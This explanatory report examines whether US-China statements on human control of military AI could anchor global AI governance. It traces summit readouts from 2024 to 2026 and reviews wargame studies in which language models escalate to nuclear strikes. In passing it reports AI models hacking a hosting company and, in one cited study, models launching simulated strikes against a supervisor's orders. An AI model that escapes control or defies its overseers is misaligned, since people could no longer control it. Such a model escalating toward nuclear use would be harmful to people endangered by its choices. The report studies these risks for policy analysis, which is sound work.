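# Can US-China common ground on military AI anchor global AI governance?

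## What would it mean for a US-China understanding to anchor global AI governance?

On 20 November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen, China, that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI), according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An understanding would anchor global AI governance if it became the base on which many other states built wider rules. The question is whether one this narrow, between the two countries that lead in AI and compete hardest over it, could do so.

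The Shenzhen claim has two precedents. In November 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, describes this as the presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks (Sullivan (2026), *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents.

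Much of what outsiders know about such meetings comes from readouts, which are summaries that one government publishes and the other need not endorse. Two readouts of the same conversation can differ in important ways. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* recounts that after the September summit, the White House wrote of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (it does not mean AI beyond human ability), and added that the leaders had agreed to use that wording. The Chinese foreign ministry went on writing "AI". After Shenzhen, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relayed an account from the state news agency Xinhua in which Xi wanted AI to stay "under human control", a phrase that could cover both chatbots and missiles. A claim that only one government makes is better evidence of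 what that government wants the public to believe than of what the other accepted.

### What counts as military AI

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, for anything from logistics and intelligence to target selection, weapons and command. The stakes vary widely across these uses.

In maintenance planning, for example, an air force can feed engine readings and repair records into a model that predicts which aircraft will need a new part next month. If the prediction is wrong, a plane sits on the ground, or a mechanic replaces a part that still works. A rival seems to have little reason to want a say in this use of AI.

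A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action to a human who decides. When used to recommend targets, it compares drone footage with intercepted signals and gives an officer a ranked list of things to strike. If the list is wrong and the officer accepts it, the wrong people die. The officer formally makes the decision, but how much judgment goes into it depends on how much time the officer has, whether the officer can see the evidence behind the ranking, and whether officers in that position ever reject a recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it.

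Software can search satellite and radar signals for signs of a missile launch, which makes it part of nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and order or prevent nuclear use. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the other side of the planet, so a leader who receives an alarm has less time than that to judge whether it is real. The 2024 US-China statement keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons with a human but does not cover warning systems, so a president could still make that decision based on a machine's assessment of whether an attack is under way.

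In November, Bessent used the phrase "major military actions". Engine parts clearly fall outside it and a nuclear launch falls inside. It is unclear whether the phrase covers a ranked target list for a single air strike, because the two governments still have to settle which operations qualify, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Norms, confidence-building measures, arms control and treaties

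Press reports use these words loosely, and the differences bear on how far an understanding could travel.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written down. A state that breaks one damages its reputation or gives others licence to do the same, but it doesn't face a court. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though no general treaty binds the nuclear powers to refrain. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison call that record a de facto moratorium.

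A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other without changing either side's forces. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the September dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures. She points out that they restrain neither country's AI and include no means of enforcement or of verifying compliance.

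In arms control, rivals agree to limit weapons or their use. Kissinger and Allison define the term broadly to include "tacit and explicit constraints". They count both the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an informal agreement between Washington and Moscow not to interfere with each other's surveillance. Lonergan seems to use a stricter definition, since the lack of verification is one of her reasons for not applying the term.

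A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, usually once they have ratified it. The term refers only to this legal form, so a treaty can limit missiles, set up a hotline or protect migratory birds.

The Shenzhen claim does not fit neatly into these terms. A mutual promise never to let a machine start a major military action would limit how both sides use their weapons, so by Kissinger and Allison's loose standard it would be arms control in substance. But the promise has no written text or means of verification, and so far only one government has described it in those terms. "Proposed norm" is about the strongest label that fits. Few expect it to become a binding agreement soon. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future in The Straits Times' preview of the talks.

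### The rules that exist now

Global AI governance has no central institution. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, argued that governing AI would require a "regime complex", meaning several institutions with different members and functions, and the present arrangement roughly fits that description. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The Council of Europe has a framework convention on AI, which states outside Europe may join. Separate series of summits cover AI in general and military AI. Individual jurisdictions also have their own laws, including the EU's AI Act, China's rules on generative AI and the statutes of several US states.

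The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both exclude defence. A US-China understanding on military AI would therefore be useful because it would cover an area where the wider rules are thinnest, but it would have no obvious place within them. The patchwork of AI rules may also be splitting. *Digital Disintegration*, a scholarly article, argues that competing technology blocs are replacing rules-based multilateralism. If that is right, a promise between the two largest blocs would matter more than its brevity suggests, because few other commitments would include both.

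Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) object to this framing. They analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine major international bodies and argue that most of the world is already building its own AI governance around domestic solutions to shared problems, while Western strategists focus on the contest between the US and China. On that view, the wider rules may develop without an anchor or with a different one, so any test of whether a US-China understanding anchors global governance has to allow for those outcomes.

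### How two powers could anchor wider rules

One way a US-China understanding could anchor global governance is by setting a precedent that other states copy. Something like this has happened with privacy law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, reports in *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* (2023) that nearly 150 countries had adopted privacy laws, most of them resembling the EU's, and that past a certain tipping point a government finds it hard to justify doing anything else. If Biden and Xi's November 2024 promise of human control were spreading in this way, its wording would appear in the official policy of the seven other nuclear-armed states, and later in the military doctrine of states without nuclear weapons and in draft UN resolutions. These statements would also have to come after November 2024, because a government that made the promise earlier was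 not copying it from Biden and Xi.

There are reasons to expect limits on military AI to spread more slowly than privacy rules did. EU privacy law spread partly because companies wanted access to the European market and found one worldwide policy cheaper. An army has no comparable reason to adopt another's restraint; it would do so out of conviction, under pressure, or because its main rival had. Other countries could copy the 2024 sentence, but the Shenzhen understanding gives them no text to copy as long as it consists of a Treasury Secretary's remarks on television.

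An understanding could also work as a channel through which two governments get used to meeting about one danger and then start discussing others. The subjects around the Shenzhen talks were broad from the start, ranging from attacks on infrastructure and bioweapons to military use, mass surveillance and AI agents (programs that carry out online tasks by themselves) that escape control, so their breadth isn't evidence that discussing military AI led to discussing the other risks. Better evidence would be the two sides settling something about military AI, and the same officials later using the same procedures to settle something about another risk.

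Some of the evidence would be administrative. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the real questions about the hotline are whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. It would also matter whether officials meet when their presidents do not. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and leaders who meet that often can sustain a channel that would otherwise lapse. Other governments would also have to join at some point, because a channel between only the United States and China could prevent a war but would govern only those two states, even if it covered every AI risk.

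The remaining route is joint endorsement, in which the United States and China back the same text in a wider forum and governments that had been holding out follow them. Kissinger and Allison's account of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is close to this. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened them both, and by Kissinger and Allison's count 186 countries have pledged to forgo such weapons. For military AI, the evidence would be the two powers voting the same way on a UN resolution or signing the same summit declaration, followed by a shift among states that had abstained or objected. Opposite votes would count against it, as would private expressions of support followed by both powers' absence from the public forum. Signing after nearly every other state would also count against it, because the two powers would be joining a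 regime that others had anchored.

All these signs could appear even if the understanding had no influence. If AI agents caused a disaster that frightened every government, new rules would multiply in the months after Shenzhen, many of them about human control, for reasons unrelated to Shenzhen. Crediting the two powers would also require evidence of their influence, such as drafters citing the US-China wording, a reluctant state changing its position and giving the understanding as its reason, or a stuck proposal moving forward once both powers stopped blocking it.

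### Adversaries first or democracies first

People who agree that AI needs international rules disagree about who should begin. One camp wants the United States and China to start with a narrow danger. In 2023, Kissinger and Allison proposed that Biden and Xi first talk privately about catastrophic risks. Countries with advanced AI programmes would then negotiate formally, and eventually there would be an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar case, arguing that rival powers have contained nuclear and cyber threats before.

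The other camp would start with democracies and broad rules. Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine made an early case for this in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), arguing that advanced democracies have a long history of multilateral cooperation that autocracies lack. Bradford concluded in 2023 that the best US strategy for shaping the global digital order was to cooperate more closely with the EU and other like-minded nations.

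In an interview, Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023), Bradford acknowledged that although technologically advanced democracies reach consensus more easily, a scheme without China leaves out a significant share of AI development. She also said that UN agreements include more countries but commit them to less. Those who would start with adversaries face the opposite problem, because their agreement would include China but contain very little. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether it would be easier later to add substance and members to a thin agreement between rivals, or to bring China into a fuller one that it did not help write.

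## What have the United States and China agreed about military AI?

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at several meetings since May 2024, but both governments have published the same commitment about its military use only once, in November 2024. The only specific part of that commitment concerned nuclear weapons. Every announcement since then either deals with AI in general or comes from only one of the two governments.

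### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. They issued no joint statement. The White House reported American concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* calls these the first formal talks on AI between the two countries, and reports that the talks probably did not cover who decides to use nuclear weapons.

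Six months later, the two presidents met in Lima, Peru, and the White House published two sentences on military AI. In one, the leaders promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the other, they stressed the need to weigh the risks and "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". According to Asia Financial, an official Chinese summary echoed the American wording, though China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

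The nuclear sentence is much more specific than the other. It identifies a decision that humans must make, so an outsider could at least describe a breach, such as a machine ordering a launch. The other sentence calls for prudence and responsibility, and almost any army could describe its AI programme that way without changing it.

The nuclear promise also required little of either side. Washington had spent months pressing Beijing to discuss nuclear arms, and official talks on the subject had resumed briefly and then stalled. The Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. The promise concerned who gives the order to use nuclear weapons and did not limit that build-up, which may be one reason Beijing could accept it. The next formal talks on AI took place 22 months later, under another American president.

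### Beijing, May 2026

Trump made a state visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 15 May, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported, without naming a source, that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails for the most powerful AI models. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave a more modest account, describing "constructive exchanges" on AI between the presidents and confirming that their governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Later events fit Guo's account better, since a dialogue followed in September and no text of any guardrails has appeared.

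The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Beijing also uses. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two governments' readouts and concluded that they meant different things by stability. Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine, and Liu calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". This ambiguity lets each leader claim a success, but it gives officials little to hold the other side to afterwards.

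By July, the two countries were planning talks in September, before Xi's return visit to the United States. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which draws on Reuters, describes the agenda as the risks of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI systems) and the tensions created by competition over them. Neither topic deals directly with military uses such as target selection or missile warning.

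The officials in charge had also changed. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the 2024 round as an exercise in diplomacy and scientific exchange. Citing Reuters, they say the two countries' trade negotiators took over the coordination of AI in 2026 because their teams already met often and had a fairly stable way of working. The analysts therefore expected the dialogue to lean towards export controls and the governance of AI models. This is a sensible way to keep the two countries talking, but trade negotiators don't command armed forces and would not normally negotiate an agreement about military operations.

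### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, in New York just before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented the AI discussion as part of trade consultations and described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry then called it the countries' first dialogue on AI. Given the Geneva talks, "first" presumably meant the first since Trump returned to office. Bessent gave more detail, saying that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

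The presidents' public remarks on 24 September did not match as well. That morning Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position. Hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that AI should develop "always under human control". The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, because Xi did not call for new rules. But Xi did not voice the hands-off view that Trump had attributed to China. This was a reason to wait for Beijing's own statement when Bessent attributed a view about military AI to China two months later.

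The summit produced a written text from each side. The White House issued a fact sheet late on 25 September. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it provides for a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's version is a list of eight points of consensus, published in *中美达成八点成果共识* (Xinhua, 2026). The seventh point provides for an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

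The two versions nearly match clause by clause, except on the name "super intelligence", which the White House had presented as agreed. Asked about this the next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording and that all parties could keep talking and seek consensus, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The call to seek consensus suggests that China had not agreed to the term. The reply committed China to nothing and was polite enough that Washington could ignore it.

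Neither Xinhua's seventh point nor the passages that Berkowitz quotes mention weapons, armed forces or human control. Xinhua comes closest after its eight points, where it reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum soon on crisis communication and prevention, but it does not connect the memorandum with AI.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote *Before the first AI crisis* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, before the fact sheet came out. According to the institute's summary, the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement". That was still a fair description the next morning, because each government had published its own list and nobody had signed a common text. Beijing nonetheless spoke well of the result, and by 28 September it was calling the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with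 US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### What the incident channel is for

Bessent explained the channel in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, shortly before the Shenzhen summit. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the dialogue should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, and the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. The two governments were still establishing the channel, so it was probably not yet in use in early November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same outline and includes his warning that the countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI.

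Such a channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack ordered by the other. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, its engineers would have seen an intrusion from American computers, and officials in Beijing would have had to judge whether Washington had ordered it. A quick message explaining that a company had lost control of its software, which systems the software had reached and how to shut it out could have stopped Beijing from retaliating.

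For that to work, several things have to happen within hours or days. The company has to notice what its software is doing and tell its own government. An official there has to decide that the event is serious enough to report to a rival, which means admitting a weakness. And the recipients have to believe the message, even though a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to send the same one.

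Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using it or what notice each side would owe the other. The runaway software described above seems an easy case, but a cyberattack by criminals who happen to use a Chinese model is much harder. Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, so Washington may want to report such attacks through the channel, and Beijing might take these reports as accusations. The theft of an advanced model could also count, though a government might prefer not to disclose that it had lost one.

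Neither the Chinese list nor Berkowitz's account of the American one names an office to answer the AI channel, and the officials who set it up work on trade and finance. This matters most for military accidents. If a drone with target-recognition software fired on a patrol ship in the South China Sea, Washington could use the AI channel, or the crisis line between the two militaries if their memorandum is in force by then. The published texts don't say which to use, so in a crisis the two governments might each wait for contact on a different line.

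In his speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He was talking about AI generally, and about sharing methods. Less than two weeks later, he announced something that sounded much more like a rule.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese readout, published that evening as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this statement to Xi alone, whereas it reports that the two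 sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Its account of Trump's remarks does not mention AI, and the readout does not mention the military.

Later that day Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, held the first meeting of the three countries' leaders and issued a joint declaration. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments published similar versions, differing mainly in the order of names. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists the declaration's four points, which concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and the prevention of nuclear war. None deals with AI. A sentence on human control over nuclear use would have fitted easily into the last point, and the United States and China had already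 agreed on one in 2024. Its absence is only weak evidence about the US and Chinese positions, since Russia had no part in the 2024 statement and may not have wanted it. Still, the leaders showed that they could put a shared position in writing when they chose to.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, briefed reporters that evening, and HK01's *APEC·片|王毅總結記者會足本重溫 談中俄美歷史性會晤、六大成果* (2026) carries his prepared remarks in full. He mentioned AI in connection with growth, jobs and public services. He said the meeting with Trump had given new strategic guidance for the relationship.

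Trump gave the first American account the same day, telling NBC that he and Xi both thought it a good thing to set at least some minimum limits on super intelligence. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

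In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added in the same sentence that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later, The Straits Times reports, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

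These versions would make quite different rules. Suppose that a general approves an air campaign on Monday and that software picks and strikes targets for the rest of the week with no further approval. The campaign satisfies Bessent's last version because a person was involved in launching it. It breaks the opening version, which would require a person for every strike the software decides on. Whether it breaks the middle version depends on whether the "action" is the campaign or the single strike. "Involved" is also loose, and what each government means by human control is itself disputed. The only source for the wording is a live television interview, in which Bessent may not have chosen each word with care.

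He introduced the last version with the words "when it says that both sides agree". The "it" might refer to a document, but no document released after the talks contains the agreement.

There are still good reasons to take Bessent seriously. He attended the talks, as did He Lifeng, his counterpart in the AI dialogue. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. Rapid Response 47, a White House account on X, circulated his words the same day. Bessent also seems to have been careful about nuclear weapons, the trip's other sensitive subject, claiming only a "very robust discussion" about containing their growth, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That fits the three-way declaration, which promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but gives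 no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The officials at the meeting were an unlikely group to settle a rule for armed forces. 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists diplomats, economic officials and political aides on both sides, but nobody from either defence ministry. The two presidents command their armed forces and can commit to such a rule themselves, but settling a rule on autonomy in "major military actions" would normally require someone present who knows what the armed forces already let machines do.

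Trump's description was also looser than Bessent's. At the White House on 20 November he said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", a future plan for which he gave no details of content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If the presidents left even minimum limits undefined, as Trump told NBC, they can hardly have settled which military actions are major. Most likely, Xi and Trump exchanged general assurances about human control, and Bessent described them in more definite terms than either president has used in public.

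### What followed, and what is missing

The White House issued fact sheets after the Beijing and Washington summits but apparently not after Shenzhen, and it had not answered a request for comment on the agreement when Frudd published. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent's remarks left open whether the sides had a written mechanism or a schedule for more talks. According to a TechRadar headline on 28 November, neither side had yet explained how the promise would work.

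Beijing appears to have neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's claim. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported the idea of joint safeguards, but as something Trump had said, citing the American broadcaster CBS News. The lack of a denial is weak evidence for the claim, because China would have reason to stay silent either way. If Xi did make the promise, silence lets Washington commit publicly to a rule while China keeps its options open. If he didn't, a correction would spoil a friendly summit over a television interview. In September the foreign ministry took a day to answer a question about the term super intelligence. No answer to a similar question about military AI has become public, if anyone has asked one.

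Both governments had announced a November session of the AI dialogue, but no public report describes a separate meeting that month. Bessent had said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Bessent and He Lifeng both attended, so their governments may count the summit as the session.

Apart from the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, no published text from these two and a half years limits a military use of AI. None of the texts includes a penalty for breaking a promise or a way for either side to check on the other. The only firm deadline was for the November session.

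The table sets out the main statements by who made them and whether they exist in writing.

| Date | Wording | Who says so | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | No agreed wording | Each government, in its own account | No joint text |
| November 2024, Lima | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The White House, with a Chinese summary that echoes it | Yes, on both sides |
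| May 2026, Beijing | "constructive exchanges" on AI and a formal dialogue | Chinese foreign ministry spokesman | Only as reported remarks |
| 25 September 2026, Washington | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | The White House and Xinhua | Yes, in separate texts |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | AI "always remains under human control" | Xi, according to Xinhua | Yes, on the Chinese side only |
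| 20 November 2026, CNBC | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Bessent | No |
| 20 November 2026, White House | "joint guardrails", still to come | Trump | No |

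## Why would two rivals want to limit military AI?

A country has reason to limit its own weapons if it gets protection from its rival's mistakes in return. Suppose a Chinese computer wrongly detected an American nuclear attack and China fired back. Americans would die because of a Chinese error, so Washington has a stake in how carefully Beijing checks its warnings, and Beijing has the same stake in Washington's checks. China acknowledged the general danger in a 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan, that lists "strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts" among the risks of military AI.

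### How an error could start a war

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow showed an American intercontinental missile heading for the Soviet Union, and then four more. Soviet strategy called for an immediate nuclear counter-attack if warning systems detected incoming missiles. Tensions were already high because the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders believed the United States was preparing a surprise attack.

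The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He had learned in training that a real American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made little sense. He also did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had picked up nothing after several minutes. Accounts differ on whether he notified his superiors. No missile arrived, and investigators later found that a rare alignment of sunlight, high clouds and the satellites' orbits had caused the false alarm.

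Suppose something similar happens in China during a crisis over Taiwan, with software between the satellites and the officer. A sensor registers sunlight as a launch. The software combines that false signal with accurate reports of American ships and aircraft on the move, and rates an attack as probable. The signal looks more believable because tension is already high. The software recommends moving mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them. Chinese leaders have only minutes to decide, which is too little time to find a fault in a satellite.

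If they accept the recommendation, American satellites will detect real missile movements. American officers cannot know that a patch of sunlight caused them, and a country preparing to attack would move its missiles too. The officers raise their own forces' readiness, which the Chinese software counts as further evidence of an attack. By this point both sides are responding to accurate information about each other, and the original error is hard to find. Even after the Cold War, in 1995, Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert for about eight minutes when Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights.

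Software can still help in warning systems. Soviet engineers fixed the 1983 fault by cross-checking against a satellite in a different orbit, and machines can make that kind of comparison faster than people can. But Petrov also relied on his idea of how the United States would start a nuclear war, which was not in the sensor data. That is hard to teach a machine because there have been few nuclear crises to learn from. A system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

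The argument also assumes that officers would defer to the software, but there is some evidence against this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public in an experiment and found that the military group was less prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily. This is encouraging about individual officers but less so about armed forces as a whole, since the researchers caution that there are other risks, including failures caused by senior leaders' decisions.

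### Language models in simulated crises

To explore what advice AI would give in such a crisis, researchers have put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time run eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. They tested five models in three opening scenarios and ran each combination ten times. Every model escalated at the start, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose them about 7% of the time.

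*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games between two nuclear-armed superpowers, lasting 329 turns in all. On each turn, each side announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

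GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. A missile warning always comes with a deadline, so a model that seems restrained in unhurried tests may not be restrained then. Payne cautions that his deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that side knew it was an accident. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and in two of them an accident had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level. According to *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, there were 46 accidents in the 21 games, and Payne's totals for each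 model include them. The totals therefore partly reflect chance.

The scoring is a bigger problem. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Under those rules a concession nearly always loses ground, so it's not surprising that no model made one. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) went further and made a nuclear launch the winning move, with no possible retaliation and no mention of civilians in the prompt. Even then, when neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese.

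The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. The researchers asked eight American and Chinese models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model.

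GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, which makes it possible to see how much the design matters.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used or recommended nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | A launch guarantees victory and the enemy cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Escalating further than the enemy gains territory | 100% of games |
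| Payne, without a deadline | The same rules, with more time | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advice to a real country, with five options and no score | Under 2% of answers |

The figures are in different units, since a game contains many decisions while an answer contains just one. Even so, the range is too wide for any single figure to describe how the model would behave in a real crisis.

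The models' inconsistency may be the more important finding for a military adviser. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. The two most escalatory models, GLM and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and so is the least escalatory, ERNIE, so neither government can tell how escalatory a model is from its country of origin.

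Some of these tendencies may be fixable. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple interventions that need little expertise showed promise in limiting escalation in a wargame, but it tested only one small model, which had no safety training. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 more recent models in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

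### What the simulations leave out

Real command systems differ from these games in ways that could make them safer or more dangerous. They include many people, sensors and procedures, and the details are secret. No current model or simulation can capture all of that during a real crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The experiments by Payne, Touchent and Rivera and colleagues gave the models accurate reports of what the other side had done, so they provide almost no evidence of how a model would handle a false warning, which is how the 1983 case began.

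It is also unclear whether people would do better than the models. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their results. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The two groups agreed broadly but differed significantly on individual actions. The simulated teams also behaved much the same whether the researchers described their members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so a model may be a poor guide to what a particular rival would do.

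Payne doesn't expect AI to decide on nuclear war, but he told New Scientist (in a remark repeated in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*) that it may shape leaders' perceptions and timelines. If he is right, the case for limits doesn't depend on models being unusually warlike. A false alarm, a short deadline and a suspicious rival were already dangerous without AI in 1983. AI adds a confident recommendation that might change if someone asked again.

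### Two games with different outcomes

A shared danger doesn't guarantee an agreement, because each side might hope that only the other will show restraint. Game theory helps to distinguish cases where a promise is enough from those where it isn't. Suppose each government must either keep humans in control of some military decision or delegate it to machines, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how a government ranks each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), in two games.

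| Outcome for a government | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep humans in control | 4 | 3 |
| It delegates and its rival keeps control | 3 | 4 |
| Both delegate | 2 | 2 |
| It keeps control and its rival delegates | 1 | 1 |

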